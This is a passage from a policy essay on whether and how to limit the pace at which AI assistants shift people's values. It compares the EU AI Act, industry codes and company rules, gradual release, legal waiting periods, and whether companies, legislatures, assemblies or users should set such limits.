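The European Union's AI Act (2024) is legally binding. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not cover honest argument, however quickly it changes people's minds. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerable people, and its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time when explaining that ban, so a company could not defend itself just by causing the harm slowly.

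A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, helps makers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most powerful models for several risks, including harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasizes influence that occurs over many turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

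| Rules | What they restrict | Decisive phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Method, with concern about scale | "bypass their rational agency" |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Method and scale | "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Misuse that changes people substantially where the stakes are high | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" |
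| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Method, where significant harm is likely | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| EU code of practice | Method and scale | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |

These rules largely restrict methods of influence rather than the speed at which values change. Their drafters may have considered limiting speed and decided against it, but it is at least as likely that they never considered it.

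### Human control and who shapes the voters

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever let AI make their most important decisions. The dispute began with a report on opinion inside Anthropic, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

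All three men say they want people to stay in charge. But voters could keep all their formal powers while AI changed how they wanted to use them. In the earlier example of a billion users, a one-point shift settled a tied referendum without any AI system making a decision. Democratic control of AI would be worth less if AI could change what the people exercising it want.

### Releasing AI gradually

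Companies can slow AI's effect on society without measuring anyone's values, by releasing their systems gradually. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, so that researchers could look for misuse between releases. In a 2023 essay, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued more broadly that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt and allows "society and AI to co-evolve".

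Gradual release can slow change in a society without slowing it in any individual. Suppose an assistant shifts each new user's values by 10 points on some scale in their first year of use and has no effect after that. If everyone gets it at once, the population's average moves by 10 points in a year. If a fifth of the population gets it each year, the average moves by 2 points a year for five years, but each user still changes by 10 points in a year.

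This should please people who want to test values before adopting them, because later users can see what happened to earlier users. It doesn't address the concern that rapid change harms the person who changes. It could also divide families for a while. If a daughter gets the assistant in the first year and her parents get it in the fifth, they will be 10 points apart for about three years.

Altman's version also differs from this example because it releases weaker systems to everyone early, rather than the same system to a few people at a time. This gives people longer to adapt to each improvement, but AI starts to influence them sooner.

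### Slowing AI capability

Proposals to slow AI development itself have a different aim. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that the industry was split over calls for a coordinated slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

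Both proposals address what AI can do, though they might slow value change as a side effect, since more capable AI would probably change jobs and families faster. But existing models can persuade people, and in the British experiments their final tuning affected persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power did. A company could therefore make its assistant more influential without making it more capable.

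### Delays that the law already imposes

Lawmakers often make people wait before a lasting choice takes effect. Europeans who buy something online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. A Californian divorce cannot become final until six months after one spouse serves papers on the other. In Oregon, terminally ill people who want a doctor's help to die must normally ask twice, at least 15 days apart. Both houses of the Dutch parliament must approve a constitutional amendment, wait for an election to the lower house, and then approve it again by two-thirds majorities.

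All these rules delay an act without limiting how fast people may change their minds. People sign nothing when their values change, and the change often has no date, so a waiting period would have no clear starting point. It would be easier to require a delay before people act on new values in ways they cannot reverse. An assistant that had helped a woman decide to leave her husband could suggest that she wait a month before filing for divorce. Like the pauses discussed earlier, this would help against passing influence but not against an assistant that had spent eight years turning her against him.

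The Dutch rule makes politicians wait for an election, which lets voters, and usually some new members of parliament, judge a decision they did not make. A woman who waits a month but keeps discussing the divorce with the same assistant gets no such second opinion, and would probably learn more from an evening with her sister.

Since 2020 Oregon has let people skip the 15-day wait if they are likely to die before it ends. Lawmakers could write that exemption because doctors can identify those patients. A similar exemption for changes of values would be much harder to write, because a delay may harm someone other than the person whose values are changing, like the daughter whose father was dividing his savings.

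### Whose values a limit would favour

A limit on value change favours the values people hold when it begins. A limit that covers only AI's influence favours them less, but it also favours values that spread in other ways. For example, if one campaign can afford television advertising and its rival relies on AI assistants to talk to voters, the limit would slow only the rival.

Whoever enforced the limit would also gain power over opinion, mainly by deciding what the limit covered. Someone would have to rule on whether advice to stop smoking, or news of a massacre, counts as moving people's values. Suppose the limit is a shift of 2 points a year, but the enforcer classes arguments for its favourite cause as "information", and these move people by 5 points a year. Over ten years, its own side could gain up to 50 points while the other side gained at most 20, without the enforcer writing any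 propaganda.

Anthropic's constitution contains three questions for judging whether power is legitimate, which are good to ask about anyone who might set a limit: whether they got the power by a process widely seen as fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

### Companies and their competitors

Companies could act soonest, because they control the training of their systems and already have users' conversations. They can also publish their rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do. But they are hard to hold accountable. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude drew on sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. By January 2026 the company had replaced them with a 79-page document, which an article in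 Lawfare calls constitutional "in Name Only". The new version may well be better, but no outsider had to approve it, and Anthropic could replace a limit on pace just as easily.

A company that limited its influence while its rivals did not might also achieve nothing. Suppose a careful company has 40 per cent of all users and moves their values by 1 point a year, while its rivals have the other 60 per cent and move them by 2. The average user moves by 1.6 points. If the careful company halves its influence but loses half its users to the rivals, the average rises to 1.7 points. The limit would have lowered the average only if fewer than a third of the company's users had left.

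Nobody knows how many users would leave an assistant that limited how fast it shifted their values. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated lost engagement when they penalised it for shifting preferences, and Claude's users rated the riskier conversations more highly. But people might not notice a limit, and some might choose an assistant because it had one. An agreement among all the large companies would solve the problem of competition, but it would let a handful of executives decide how fast a billion people's values may change.

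### Legislatures, citizens' assemblies and users

Voters can remove legislators who set a bad limit, and a law would bind every company in the country. But legislators have an interest in what voters think. A government that was popular when it passed the law would gain from slowing any change of opinion, and an authoritarian government could use the law to stop people from losing faith in the regime. A legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the limit in law and leaving measurement to an independent body, much as many governments leave interest rates to a central bank. It could also exempt political argument, although many people would most want protection for their political views.

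Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people who don't have to seek re-election. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended much wider access. About 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban in a 2018 referendum. An assembly could set a limit that expires after a few years unless a newly drawn assembly renews it. It would be odd for an assembly to limit how fast values change, though, since assemblies and deliberative polls work partly by letting people change their minds over a few weekends.

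An assembly's authority depends on who writes its questions and whether anyone has to follow its answers. OpenAI has asked members of the public to rank its models' replies to questions it chose, and compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The high overall agreement is not very reassuring, because a limit on value change would need rules about politics and contested beliefs.

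Individual users have the best claim to decide how fast their own values should change. If each user sets her own limit, nobody gains power over anyone else's opinions, and no company or government can grant exceptions. But users cannot see or prevent a small shift across a whole population, and young children cannot sensibly choose for themselves. A mother who turns off her limit also affects her son, who had no say. These are reasons to give legislatures or assemblies some authority over average shifts in the population and over products for children, but not over how quickly an adult may change her own mind.

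### Having no limit is also a choice

A supporter of limits can reply that developers already influence how fast people change. They decide whether an assistant remembers its users, how it responds to complaints about a friend, and whether training rewards it for keeping people talking. If developers set no limit, their commercial decisions determine the pace, and voters haven't approved those decisions either.

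This is true, so companies cannot disclaim responsibility for their products' effects by calling themselves neutral. But it does not show that a limit would be better. A company that sets no limit does not have to record each user's values or decide which changes deserve an exemption. Its customers can also leave for a rival, whereas a legal limit on every assistant would be much harder to escape.

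A legislature could begin with a less intrusive rule, requiring the largest companies to run the experiment described earlier, which compares ordinary users with a few who get a plain version of the assistant, and to publish the average difference in their values each year. The rule wouldn't give anyone the power to slow the change. If the results showed that users were steadily coming to value career success more and family less, voters could debate whether they objected.
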